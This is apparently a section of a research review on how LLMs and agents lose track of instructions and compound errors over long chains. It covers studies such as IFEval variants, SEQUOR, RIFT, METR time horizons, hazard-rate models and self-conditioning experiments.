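Mittal took 90 prompts from IFEval, six for each of 15 types of formatting rule. Each prompt contains a task and a rule, such as writing an article in capital letters. She added an unrelated task after the words "Additionally, please also complete the following". The added task was a trivia question, a multiple-choice question, one or more school arithmetic problems, or a news article to summarise. The wording of the rule stayed the same, and a program checked whether the reply followed it. The table shows the share of replies that followed the rule without an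 added task, then the change in percentage points with each added task.

| Added task | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| Trivia question | −3.9 | −6.3 | −1.1 |
| Multiple-choice question | −4.1 | −11.8 | −2.7 |
| One arithmetic problem | −2.5 | −10.7 | −7.0 |
| Three arithmetic problems | −15.0 | −4.8 | −4.4 |
| Five arithmetic problems | −3.8 | −20.7 | −1.9 |
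| Article to summarise | −8.6 | −10.4 | −2.1 |

Mittal gives the losses as 2% to 21%, though the smallest in her results is 1.1 points. Every added task lowered compliance in every model, which supports the idea that the task competes with the rule. But if work on the task crowds out the rule, more work should lower compliance further, and it often didn't. Compliance in o4-mini fell by 15 points with three arithmetic problems but by less than 4 with five. The reversal may be noise, since the confidence intervals for the two scores overlap.

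Compliance fell most for rules that apply at the end of an answer. When Mittal added one arithmetic problem, compliance with a rule to finish on an exact phrase fell by 50 points in DeepSeek and by 17 in each of the other models. Compliance with rules that banned certain words did not fall in any model. Her explanation is that a ban applies to every token, so the model can follow it throughout the answer. A required ending is due only once, after hundreds of tokens about something else, and by then the instruction has less influence on what the model writes. The figures are rough because she used six prompts per type of rule.

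Mittal also read all 187 replies in which the model completed the added task correctly but broke a rule that it had followed without that task. In 44 of them, the required ending appeared in the middle of the reply. This suggests another explanation, which is that the model applied the rule to the first task instead of the whole reply. For example, one prompt asked for a rap that ended with "Peace!" and said that no words should follow. The model finished the rap with "Peace!" and then wrote the added news summary.

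Most of the other failures were similar. Mittal describes 169 of the 187 replies as following the rule in one part and breaking it in another. Some prompts leave unclear whether the rule covers both parts. One asked for exactly three dog names as bullet points, followed by an arithmetic problem. The model gave three names and then used dashes in its arithmetic, which the program counted as four more bullet points. A person might have done the same. Other prompts apply the rule to the "entire" reply, so ambiguity can't account for all the failures. Repeating the experiment with prompts that explicitly apply every rule to both tasks would show how much of the loss this ambiguity explains.

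In a smaller experiment, Mittal combined up to five rules with zero, one or three arithmetic problems. Going from no problems to three reduced the share of replies that followed every rule from 87% to 69% in o4-mini, from 88% to 73% in DeepSeek and from 98% to 86% in Llama. More work did lead to more failures here, but each combination had only ten prompts, and the same question about scope applies.

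If rules and tasks compete, rules should also make the task harder, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that tasks interfere with rules. Mittal reports that a formatting rule cut o4-mini's accuracy on sets of three arithmetic problems from 93% to 27%. However, the 93% is an average over single questions, so the comparison mixes the effect of the rule with the difficulty of answering three problems at once. In Harada and colleagues' coding test, the share of working programs stayed fairly stable as the number of style rules grew.

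### Distance from the instruction

Every tool call puts more text between an agent's standing instructions and its next answer. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) tested how well models keep following an instruction over a 50-turn conversation, where each turn is a user's message and the model's reply. They took rules from real conversations with chatbots, such as "Don't use any pronouns", and removed those that were too vague to judge or that models follow anyway. Another model wrote 50 everyday questions for each of 200 invented users. An LLM judge checked every reply from 11 models against the rules in force at that point.

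| When the rules arrive | Average drop in accuracy from turn 1 to turn 50 |
|---|---|
| One rule at the start | 26% |
| Three rules at the start | 38% |
| One rule at the start, then two more added later | 63% |
| Rules added or replaced at random | 27% |

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost at most 12% with one rule, 25% with three from the start and 40% when rules were added. (The abstract gives smaller drops than the table, apparently because several of its figures are for the best model and not the average.)

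The strongest evidence that distance matters comes from conversations in which a new rule replaced the old one every ten turns. Accuracy returned to its initial level after each replacement, even at turn 41, so a long conversation doesn't stop a model from following a recent instruction. Length may still have an effect, because accuracy often fell faster after a replacement than it had at the start.

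The experiment complicates this account because its program dropped the oldest messages when a conversation became too long for a model's context. A model could then break a rule from the first turn because the rule was no longer in its input. This can't explain the losses in the random condition, where every active rule was at most 15 turns old, but it could explain part of the 26% drop with a single rule. A similar loss could occur in any agent that discards old messages.

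Models didn't always follow more recent rules better. In the conversations where three rules arrived five turns apart, the third came at turn 11. From then on, models did worse than in conversations where all three rules had been there from the start. If distance from the instruction were the only factor, they would have done better, because two of the rules were newer. Canaverde and colleagues suggest that models have difficulty retaining the earlier rules or working out how the rules fit together. Instructions scattered across several messages may therefore be harder to follow than the same instructions in one place.

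Kutomanov criticises the use of a judge, and the judge did make errors. In a separate test, it rejected 11.5% of the replies that followed a rule and accepted 0.7% of those that broke one. But a constant error rate can't create a decline. If the true accuracy is $a$, the judge reports

$$0.885a + 0.007(1-a) = 0.007 + 0.878a$$

so a true drop of 30 points would show up as about 26. The judge's errors would have to increase with the length of the conversation to produce the decline, and Kutomanov points out that the data don't rule this out. The recovery after each replacement makes it unlikely, since a judge that got worse over time would also mark replies to the new rules as failures.

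The distance from an instruction can also grow within one long answer. Kutomanov's review cites LongGenBench, which tests models on writing texts of 16,000 or 32,000 tokens with particular facts in particular places, such as a birthday in the right entry of a diary. Models began to depart noticeably from the instructions after about 4,000 tokens. This distance could also have contributed to the trouble with required endings in Mittal's experiment.

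### Order and structure

The way a prompt arranges its instructions can also make it hard to follow. Jaffe, Reicin and Choi (2026), in *RIFT*, gave models between 10 and 300 quiz questions in one prompt, each followed by an instruction about which question to answer next. In sequential prompts, the instruction always pointed to the next question on the list. In jumping prompts, which used the same questions, it pointed somewhere else, for example from question 1 to question 19, in a pattern that visited every question once. The model had to return only a list of answers in the order the instructions set. The table gives average accuracy.

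| Model | Questions asked separately | Sequential prompt | Jumping prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.3% | 17.8% | 4.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 84.8% | 55.1% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 55.7% | 27.2% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 67.1% | 34.4% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 75.3% | 40.0% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 80.5% | 51.9% | 9.3% |

Accuracy fell sharply in every model when the order changed. The "Thinking" models, which use a reasoning mode, did better than the versions without it. The smaller Thinking model even beat the larger Instruct model on jumping prompts. Jaffe and colleagues observed that models without reasoning mostly ignored the instructions to jump, while reasoning models tended to loop or stop early.

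The scoring may exaggerate this collapse. An answer counts only if it is in the right position, so skipping one question can cause every later answer to be marked wrong. Depending on the model, between 33% and 60% of the answers marked wrong were correct answers to a different question in the prompt.

The average prompt had 155 questions. If a model knew every answer but had a 1% chance of losing its place at each question, and never found it again, about half of its answers would be in the right position on average. With a 5% chance, only about 12% would be. A fairly small increase in the rate of slips could therefore produce a drop like that of gpt-oss-120b, from 55% to 14%. This is error propagation within a single step, and it would matter in a chain that passes on an unlabelled list. Asking the model to write the question number beside each answer would show how much of the drop comes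 from misplaced answers.

RIFT is an extreme case, because few prompts tell a model to answer question 19 after question 1. Order has milder effects in ordinary lists. In the IFScale results, as Kutomanov reports them, models followed early and late keywords about equally well when the list was short. At 150 to 200 keywords, they missed the late ones noticeably more often. With even longer lists, the difference faded and errors occurred throughout. A model may therefore be more likely to miss an important rule near the end of a long list, although Kutomanov cites other work in which some models favoured the later items.

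### How the scoring method changes the picture

The evidence on number depends heavily on who or what checks the answers. Harada and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the same kind of replies that their program had checked:

| Number of rules | All rules followed, according to the program | All rules followed, according to the LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57.4% | 81.5% |
| 10 | 21.3% | 65.7% |

When the number of rules rose from five to ten, the score fell 36 points by the program's count but only 16 by the judge's. With ten rules, about four in five replies broke at least one, but someone who relied on the judge would conclude that models handle ten rules fairly well.

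This is the reverse of what Hua and colleagues found for quiz answers, where the judge recognised correct answers that a rigid rule had missed. The difference is probably due to the task, since a language model is better suited to deciding whether two phrases mean the same thing than to checking that a reply has exactly 12 sentences, which a program can do well. Programs make mistakes too. According to Kutomanov, the original IFEval checker could miss a required phrase if the model had put it in bold, but such mistakes are too minor to explain a gap of 44 points. Vasileva also uses only programs to check the rules in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*.

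Judges sometimes err on the strict side. The SEQUOR judge was much more likely to reject a good reply than to accept a bad one. It checked one rule at a time, and the researchers had selected rules that several judges agreed on, which may have made judging easier.

The same problem affects gates. If a developer uses GPT-4o in this way to check a step with ten rules, it approves 65.7% of the replies. At most 21.3% of all replies are fully correct, so at least 44.4% are faulty but approved, which is more than half of all the faulty replies. A gate that checks each rule with a program, where possible, would stop far more of them.

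### Prompts from real agents

Most of these experiments use artificial prompts, but *AGENTIF* (2025) collects 707 instructions from 50 real agent applications. The instructions average 1,717 tokens and contain about 11.9 requirements each, such as which tool to use or what to do under certain conditions. The best model followed fewer than 30% of the instructions perfectly. Models scored lower on longer instructions and had particular difficulty with requirements involving tools or conditions.

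A model can score low on whole prompts even if it follows most of the requirements in them. If it followed each of 11.9 requirements 90% of the time, independently, it would follow all of them only 29% of the time. For an agent, though, a single missed requirement may be the one the task depends on.

The best score is from May 2025, and newer models probably do better. Kutomanov cites a later benchmark, AdvancedIF, in which experts wrote 1,645 conversations with up to 20 criteria each. GPT-5 in reasoning mode met every criterion in 77.9% of the conversations. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the prompts differ and AdvancedIF's judge often disagreed with the experts about individual criteria.

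Agent prompts also combine the conditions that the experiments try to separate. A long prompt tends to have more rules, more work to do and more text between a rule and the point where it applies. *AGENTIF* can show that long instructions are harder to follow, but not which of these factors is responsible. To find out, an experiment could start with one real agent prompt and change a single feature at a time. It could replace half the rules with neutral text of the same length, move part of the work to another step, or put the rules in the order the agent needs them. Running each version repeatedly, with a program checking the same few rules each time, would show which change helps most. The most helpful change may well differ between models, since Mittal's extra tasks reduced performance only a little for Llama-3.3-70B but considerably for DeepSeek-V3.1.

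## Whether errors multiply at a steady rate as chains grow longer

If every step in a chain is equally likely to fail, a developer can measure step accuracy on a short chain and calculate how often a long one will succeed. The calculation will be inaccurate if the failure rate changes during the chain or if the agent repairs its mistakes. Harada and colleagues found a similar problem within single prompts, where predictions based on success rates measured one rule at a time were much too high.

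### The compounding argument

The best-known use of the product rule is an argument by Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when he made it. He had put it forward in 2023, and LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, set it out on a single slide. The slide shows all possible token sequences as a tree, with the correct answers as one part of it. Each token has a probability $e$ of taking the model out of that part, so an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

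$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

This falls towards zero as $n$ grows, and LeCun concluded that only a major redesign would fix it. He was still making the claim in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

Like the product rule, the argument assumes that errors occur independently at a constant rate and that the model never recovers from one. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun himself has called independence a strong assumption.

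The formula also doesn't specify the value of $e$. If $e$ were 1% per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be correct about once in 23,000 attempts. Models often write correct answers of that length, so if the formula holds, the rate of fatal errors per token must be far below 1%.

### How long a chain can be

The same rule applies to an agent's steps, with step accuracy $p$ in place of $1-e$. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn it around and ask how many steps a model can complete at a given success rate $s$. This number is the horizon length $H$. Setting $p^H = s$ and taking logarithms of both sides gives

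$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

If each step independently has a 99% chance of being correct, a chain of about 69 steps ($\ln 0.5 / \ln 0.99$) has a 50% chance of success. With a step accuracy of 99.9%, that length rises to about 693 steps.

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.6 | 2.1 | less than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
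| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

The last column gives some grounds for pessimism. An agent that gets 999 steps in 1,000 right can chain only ten steps if the whole chain must succeed 99% of the time. At any fixed accuracy below 100%, a long enough chain will almost certainly fail.

Sinha and colleagues draw an optimistic conclusion from the same formula. At high accuracy, halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon. Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% and then to 99.75% looks like slowing progress on a benchmark of short tasks, but it extends the 50% horizon from 69 steps to 138 and then 277. Whether the formula gives reason for optimism about long chains therefore depends on how fast step accuracy improves and how reliable the chain has to be. Both the optimistic and pessimistic conclusions may not hold if the formula's assumptions fail.

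### Agents that recover

Models that write out their reasoning sometimes reach a wrong answer, notice the problem and correct it. A commenter in *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues that this refutes the idea that the probability of error simply accumulates with length, because that probability can fall partway through an answer.

Another commenter defends a different version of LeCun's claim. In this version, small differences between a model's text and human text add up, so a long output becomes extremely unlikely as human writing, and the model has to continue from text unlike its training data. The reply is that unlikely text can still be true and coherent. The commenter also accepts that some abilities may never break down. For example, a model can learn to carry on after a small grammatical slip because the internet contains plenty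 of slips followed by correct text. It has less material for learning to recover from scientific mistakes, because papers rarely show mistakes being corrected.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, proposes a simple model with recovery. At each step, a run that is on track goes off track with probability $e$, and a run that is off track returns with probability $r$. The probability of being on track after $n$ steps is then

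$$P_n = \frac{r}{r+e} + \frac{e}{r+e}(1-e-r)^n$$

With a per-step error rate $e$ of 1% and a recovery rate $r$ of 10%, the success rate levels off at about 91% however long the chain gets. Without recovery, the same error rate would reduce it to 50% by step 69.

Some errors can't be undone, though, such as an email sent to the wrong client. Suppose the agent repairs 90% of its errors and the rest are fatal. Success then decays exponentially again, but at 0.1% per step instead of 1%, so it falls to 50% after about 693 steps. Miranda suggests fitting models with and without recovery to success rates at different chain lengths, but reports no results.

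### Errors at a few decisive points

The errors that matter may also be concentrated in a few places. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, divide an answer's $n$ tokens into $k$ key tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators, and a remainder that grammar and the surrounding text largely determine. This gives two error rates:

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k (1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

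They argue that $e_{\text{non}}$ approaches zero as context accumulates and that $k$ grows more slowly than $n$, perhaps stopping at some maximum for each task. If an answer has ten key tokens, each with a 1% error rate, and its other tokens are always correct, the answer is correct about 90% of the time, however long it is.

The evidence that $k$, the number of key tokens, grows slowly is weak. Arbuzov and colleagues mainly rely on a measurement that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context, a share they describe as stable. But if the share is stable, $k$ grows in proportion to the answer's length, $n$. An answer of 1,000 tokens would have 90 key tokens and be correct 40% of the time, while one of 2,000 tokens would be correct 16% of the time, so accuracy would still decay exponentially, though at a lower rate. They also argue that a majority vote over several attempts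 couldn't help if errors were uniform, but it could, because wrong attempts can differ from each other while correct ones agree. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured all the quantities in their formula on one benchmark.

The idea may apply better to agents than to tokens. In the currency example, the conversion matters far more than the wording of the summary. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* traced most unrecoverable failures to a flawed plan in the first step. If that is typical, a run that gets past the planning step is less likely to fail afterward, so the failure rate falls as the chain continues.

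### METR's time horizons and the half-life

Most of the data on long tasks comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. METR's 2025 paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, measures a task's length by how long it takes people with relevant expertise. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR ran each model about eight times per task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fitted a curve of success against the logarithm of task length. The paper put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

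The philosopher Toby Ord noticed that a very simple rule could explain the shape of these curves. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has a constant hazard rate, which is the chance that a run fails in the next minute, given that it has not failed yet. The minutes are those a person would need. Success then decays like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life:

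$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

An agent with a half-life of one hour completes a two-hour task 25% of the time and a four-hour task about 6% of the time. This is the horizon formula with minutes in place of steps, so it also gives the horizon at other success rates. The 80% horizon should be $\ln 0.8 / \ln 0.5$, or 0.322, of the 50% horizon. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, any of which can cause the whole task to fail, and that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

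The prediction fits later models less well. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) refitted the curves to METR's public data, including the newer version of its task suite. The ratios below follow from the slopes of those curves.

| Model | 50% horizon (minutes) | 80% horizon with a constant hazard | 80% horizon on the fitted curve | Ratio on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 218 | 70 | 55 | 0.25 |
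| GPT-5 | 241 | 78 | 42 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 294 | 95 | 52 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 664 | 214 | 68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1,029 | 331 | 129 | 0.13 |

None of the ten models with horizons of at least 100 minutes on the newer suite has a ratio above about 0.25. Zhao gives no margin of error for the slopes, so the differences between models may be noise. But all ten ratios are below 0.322, and a constant hazard doesn't explain that.

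Horizon estimates depend on which tasks are used. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) says that the new estimates generally lie within the old confidence intervals, but those intervals are wide. In Zhao's calculations, which differ somewhat from METR's own, GPT-5's horizon is 121 minutes on the old suite and 241 on the new one. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) warns that the original tasks all came from software engineering or research. Ord reports that METR also notes that these tasks were automatically scorable, had loose resource limits and involved no other agents. The results therefore provide little evidence about hand-offs between agents, and they measure task length by how long humans take, which may not be proportional to the number of steps.

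### A hazard rate that appears to fall

Hamilton (2026) thought a constant hazard implausible, because the risk of failure changes with age in most things that can fail. In a blog post, he fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows for this:

$$S(t) = \exp\left(-(t/\lambda)^\kappa\right)$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the time scale and $\kappa$ sets the shape. If $\kappa$ is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. If $\kappa$ is above 1, failure becomes more likely as time passes, as with a car part that wears out. If $\kappa$ is below 1, the longer a run has lasted, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute.

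Hamilton found $\kappa$ below 1 for every model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. Larger models had lower hazard rates overall, but their $\kappa$ was no closer to the human value. He suggested that people rarely fail once they have understood a task well enough to get through the first few minutes, while models keep making random errors throughout.

In February 2026, Ord withdrew the constant-hazard model in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, mainly because every model's $\kappa$ was significantly below 1. The table shows the difference this makes for an imaginary agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, using $\kappa = 0.6$, which Ord considers typical.

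| | Constant hazard ($\kappa = 1$) | Falling hazard ($\kappa = 0.6$) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% horizon | 8.7 minutes | 31 seconds |
| 80% horizon | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Success on a 40-hour task | 6% | 20% |

A falling hazard helps agents on very long tasks but makes high reliability harder to achieve on short ones. The extreme figures deserve little trust, though. With the human value of 0.37, the same calculation gives a 99% horizon of less than half a second. Hamilton also found that the log-logistic, the type of curve METR uses, fits about as well as the Weibull, with each fitting better for seven models. Yet Ord notes that the Weibull gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the log-logistic does, and he calls horizons at that level deeply uncertain.

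### A mixture of easy and hard tasks

A curve of this shape can also arise when the hazard never falls within any task. Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy, and the agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of them. The other half are hard, and the chance is 30% per hour. Both rates stay constant throughout each task.

The average success rate is 60% for one-hour tasks, 45% for two-hour tasks, 38% for three and 33% for four. Treating these figures as a single survival curve gives a failure rate of 40% in the first hour, 25% in the second, 16% in the third and 12% in the fourth. The runs still going after three hours are mostly on easy tasks, so the falling rate doesn't show that the agent becomes more reliable as it works. Ord raised the possibility of this selection effect in a 2025 footnote.

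Zhao shows that many of METR's fitted curves, and any Weibull curve with $\kappa$ of at most 1, could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard. They could also come from tasks whose hazard rises, if the tasks differ enough in difficulty. A fitted $\kappa$ of 0.6 therefore shows only that the value within tasks is at least 0.6, and measuring the average curve more precisely would not narrow that range.

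Running the same task twice helps distinguish the mixture from an agent for which all tasks of a given length are equally hard and the hazard really falls, from 40% in the first hour to 12% in the fourth. The two have identical success rates on single runs but differ in how often they succeed twice on the same task.

| Task length | One run succeeds | Both runs succeed, easy and hard tasks | Both runs succeed, equal tasks with a falling hazard |
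|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 60% | 45% | 36% |
| 2 hours | 45% | 33% | 20% |
| 4 hours | 33% | 22% | 11% |

In the mixture, an agent that succeeds on an easy task will probably succeed on it again. Two successes on a one-hour task are also exactly as likely as one success on a two-hour task (45%), because with a constant hazard two separate hours carry the same risk as two consecutive ones. With the falling hazard, the probability of two successes on a one-hour task is 36%, and a single run's chance of success falls to that level only when the task is between three and four hours long.

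Zhao turns this into a test by finding how many times longer a task must be for one success to be as unlikely as two successes on the original task. A factor of 2 indicates that the hazard is constant, a larger factor that it falls, and a smaller factor that it rises. In Zhao's model the factor is $2^{1/k}$, where $k$ is the Weibull shape within a task.

### What METR's repeated runs show

Zhao applied the test to METR's records of individual runs. The 95% interval for the factor was not entirely above 2 in any of the main analyses, so the data give no clear sign that the hazard falls within tasks. Zhao stresses that failing to find a decline is weaker than finding evidence against one.

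The five models with the longest horizons in the older release show the opposite pattern. Their estimated factors lie between about 1.2 and 1.4, and all five intervals are below 2. GPT-5 was about as likely to succeed twice on a one-hour task as once on a 74-minute task. Zhao cites other work with a similar result, in which the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time is about 2.4 times shorter than the length for one run, whereas a constant hazard would make it four times shorter.

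This result depends on several assumptions. Runs of a task must be independent once its difficulty is taken into account. If a faulty server makes several runs fail together, the task looks harder than it is and the factor comes out too low. The figures above therefore use only pairs of runs from different batches, but this doesn't remove the effect of a fault that persists across batches. The mix of easy and hard tasks must also be the same at every length, METR must not have rerun tasks because of earlier results, and the average curve must be log-logistic. Zhao says these conditions can't be verified from the data.

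Results from the newer release are less clear. Only five of its ten leading models have enough runs in separate batches, and three of those have intervals below 2. When Zhao used all pairs of runs, nine of the ten models had intervals below 2. But none did when the analysis included only tasks that METR had timed people on, or only tasks with estimated times. Smaller samples may explain some of this difference. Zhao also mentions errors in the human times and differences between the two groups of tasks, but doesn't settle on an explanation. Zhao, the sole author, states that AI assistants did much of the derivation and coding. The mathematical identity behind the test is easy to check by hand, but the reanalysis needs independent replication.

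Even a firm result below 2 would have two possible explanations. The hazard might rise during a task, as it would if errors made further errors more likely, or a task that takes a person twice as long might be more than twice as hard for an agent. METR's tasks each have one length, so its data cannot show what would have happened if a given task had been longer.

Whether the hazard rate falls within a task matters for how developers build chains. *On Economics of A(S)I Agents*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that splitting a long plan among several agents is worse than letting one agent retry, because each new agent starts again at the high initial hazard rate. That argument holds only if the rate falls within a task. If the apparent fall comes from a mixture of easy and hard tasks, a fresh agent faces the same hazard rate as one that has been working for hours. If the rate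 rises, a fresh start might help.

### An experiment that would decide

Separating these possibilities requires running the same task many times at several lengths and scoring every step. Zhao recommends a similar design, in which the shorter versions of a task are opening sections of the longer ones.

The currency example could be adapted to test this. An agent would convert the revenues of 5, 10, 20 or 40 companies to dollars, one per step, and keep a running total. The companies would appear in a different order in each run, so that a company whose revenue is hard to convert wouldn't always come late. To separate new errors from inherited ones, scoring would follow Sinha and colleagues, who count a step as correct if it makes the right change to the previous total, even when that total was already wrong.

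| What happens in the chain | Accuracy of each step | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|
| Errors occur at a steady rate and are fatal | The same throughout | Follows $p^n$ |
| The agent repairs some errors | May be the same throughout | Higher than $p^n$ |
| The hazard falls | Higher in later steps | Higher than the early steps suggest |
| The hazard rises | Lower in later steps | Lower than the early steps suggest |
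| A few companies cause most errors | Low for those companies in any position | Depends on how many of them are included |

At 99% step accuracy, 100 runs of 40 companies each would contain only about 40 errors. That might reveal a large change in accuracy between early and late steps, but detecting a small one would take many more runs. Sinha and colleagues ran a simpler experiment of this kind, in which models add up numbers from a list, and found that step accuracy fell as the run went on.

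## Whether a model's own earlier errors make its later steps worse

Step accuracy could fall during a run for three reasons. The context gets longer, and models tend to use a long context less reliably than a short one. The context also accumulates the model's own errors, which the model may treat as a pattern to continue. Finally, long sequences of dependent steps may be hard for models whatever the context contains. In an ordinary run, the context length, the number of errors and the number of steps all increase together, so researchers have to change one and hold the others fixed to measure its effect.

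An earlier error can harm later steps in two ways. The first is that later steps build on the wrong result. If an agent adding up company revenues misreads the fourth company's figure, every later running total includes that error. The second is self-conditioning, in which a model errs more often when its context contains its own earlier errors. Misreading the fourth figure would then make the agent more likely to misread the fifth.

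### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. Each turn gives the model one word. The model looks up the word's number, adds it to the running total and replies with the new total, without writing out any reasoning.

The tests covered Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. A horizon of 15 turns corresponds to a constant step accuracy of about 95.5% under the horizon formula.

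These models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up a number or only had to add two numbers. When the turns supplied the numbers and the model only had to keep a running total, accuracy declined slowly. Most of the difficulty therefore comes from looking up numbers while keeping a running total. A few failures were formatting errors. For instance, Qwen3-8B sometimes wrote a whole sum, such as "39 + 51 = 90", in the answer field instead of just the total.

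### Errors planted in the history

Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of errors from the effect of length by replacing the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format. They chose what share of these replies would be wrong and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history has no errors, the change in accuracy from turn 1 to turn 100 shows the effect of a longer context. The effect of the errors is the difference in accuracy at turn 100 between histories with different error rates.

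Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at turn 1 even when the history was correct, and it fell further as the share of planted errors rose.

Larger models overcame only the first effect. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but they still got worse as the error rate in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this comes from the same ability that lets a model learn a task from a few solved examples. Training teaches a model to predict the most likely continuation of its context, which may be another wrong total after a long series of them. Larger models are better at this prediction.

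The Gemma3 models also copied the form of their earlier replies. When the history did not include their reasoning, they stopped reasoning after a few turns, despite the prompt's instruction to think step by step. A model's own history may therefore be another reason it ignores instructions.

However, self-conditioning can't explain why Qwen3-32B fell below 50% within 15 turns. That measure counts a run as failed at its first mistake, and until then the context contains no mistakes for the model to copy. The early failures must come from the growing context or the difficulty of the steps. Self-conditioning matters in chains that can still succeed after an error, because it makes further errors more likely.

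There is some evidence of the effect outside this task. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) planted wrong answers, either as a user's suggestion or as the model's own earlier reply, then asked the same question again. Performance dropped by 38% in maths and 40% in coding across GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In smaller open models, repeating the mistake five times instead of once cut performance by at least another 14%. However, the question stays the same in these tests, so a model can fail by copying the planted answer, whereas each turn of the running-sum task has a new answer.

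Sinha and colleagues also read annotated agent failures on three benchmarks, looking for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimate that about 20% of failures on GAIA (general assistance), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation) resemble self-conditioning. These estimates are judgements about runs that had already failed, and an agent may also repeat a mistake because it doesn't know what else to try.

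### What reasoning mode changes

With reasoning mode on, the Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Reasoning models receive extra training that rewards correct results, which may weaken their tendency to continue a pattern. The program also removes their reasoning from earlier turns, so each turn starts more or less afresh. Gemma3 models asked to think step by step still self-conditioned, even when the history included artificial reasoning to match the planted answers.

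This result is hard to reconcile with Sinha and colleagues' rule of scoring only the change from the previous total. They found that the models' reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. A model that adds everything up again will return the true total, which the rule would mark wrong if the previous total was wrong. Either the models did build on the planted totals, or the test compared their replies with the true total. In the second case, a model without reasoning would be marked wrong for adding correctly to a planted wrong total, and part of its decline would come from inheriting that error, not from self-conditioning. Scoring the same replies both ways would show which explanation is right.

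In a separate test, Sinha and colleagues supplied all the words in one message and looked for the longest list that a model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. The limit was 2,176 words for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the models they tested got past six words without written reasoning. If every addition is equally reliable, these results imply a step accuracy of about 99.99% for GPT-5 and about 99.95% for Claude 4 Sonnet. The results are from 2025, and developers have since replaced these models. The test measures how much a model can do within one reply, so it doesn't show how a model handles errors from earlier replies.

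Reasoning models do worse when the context contains a complete wrong solution. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models difficult problems, either alone or with one or two incorrect draft solutions. They told the models to check each draft before solving the problem themselves. The table shows average accuracy across four sets of competition maths problems.

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
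|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 94% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 83% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 47% | 45% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52% | 36% | 36% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51% | 18% | 21% |

The two closed models lost only 2 or 3 points, while the open ones lost between 14 and 33. Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not restore their accuracy. In the Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, the new solutions were also closer in structure to the wrong draft than solutions written without one were. The drafts came from a few strong open models, so for most of the models tested, these effects come from errors in the context generally, not from the model's own errors.

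Both studies tested Qwen3 models, so the difference probably comes from the tasks. In the running-sum task, the model can ignore its earlier answers and recompute the total from the user's messages. Cheng and colleagues' prompt makes the model read through a faulty argument. So reasoning mode may help mainly when the model can start over.

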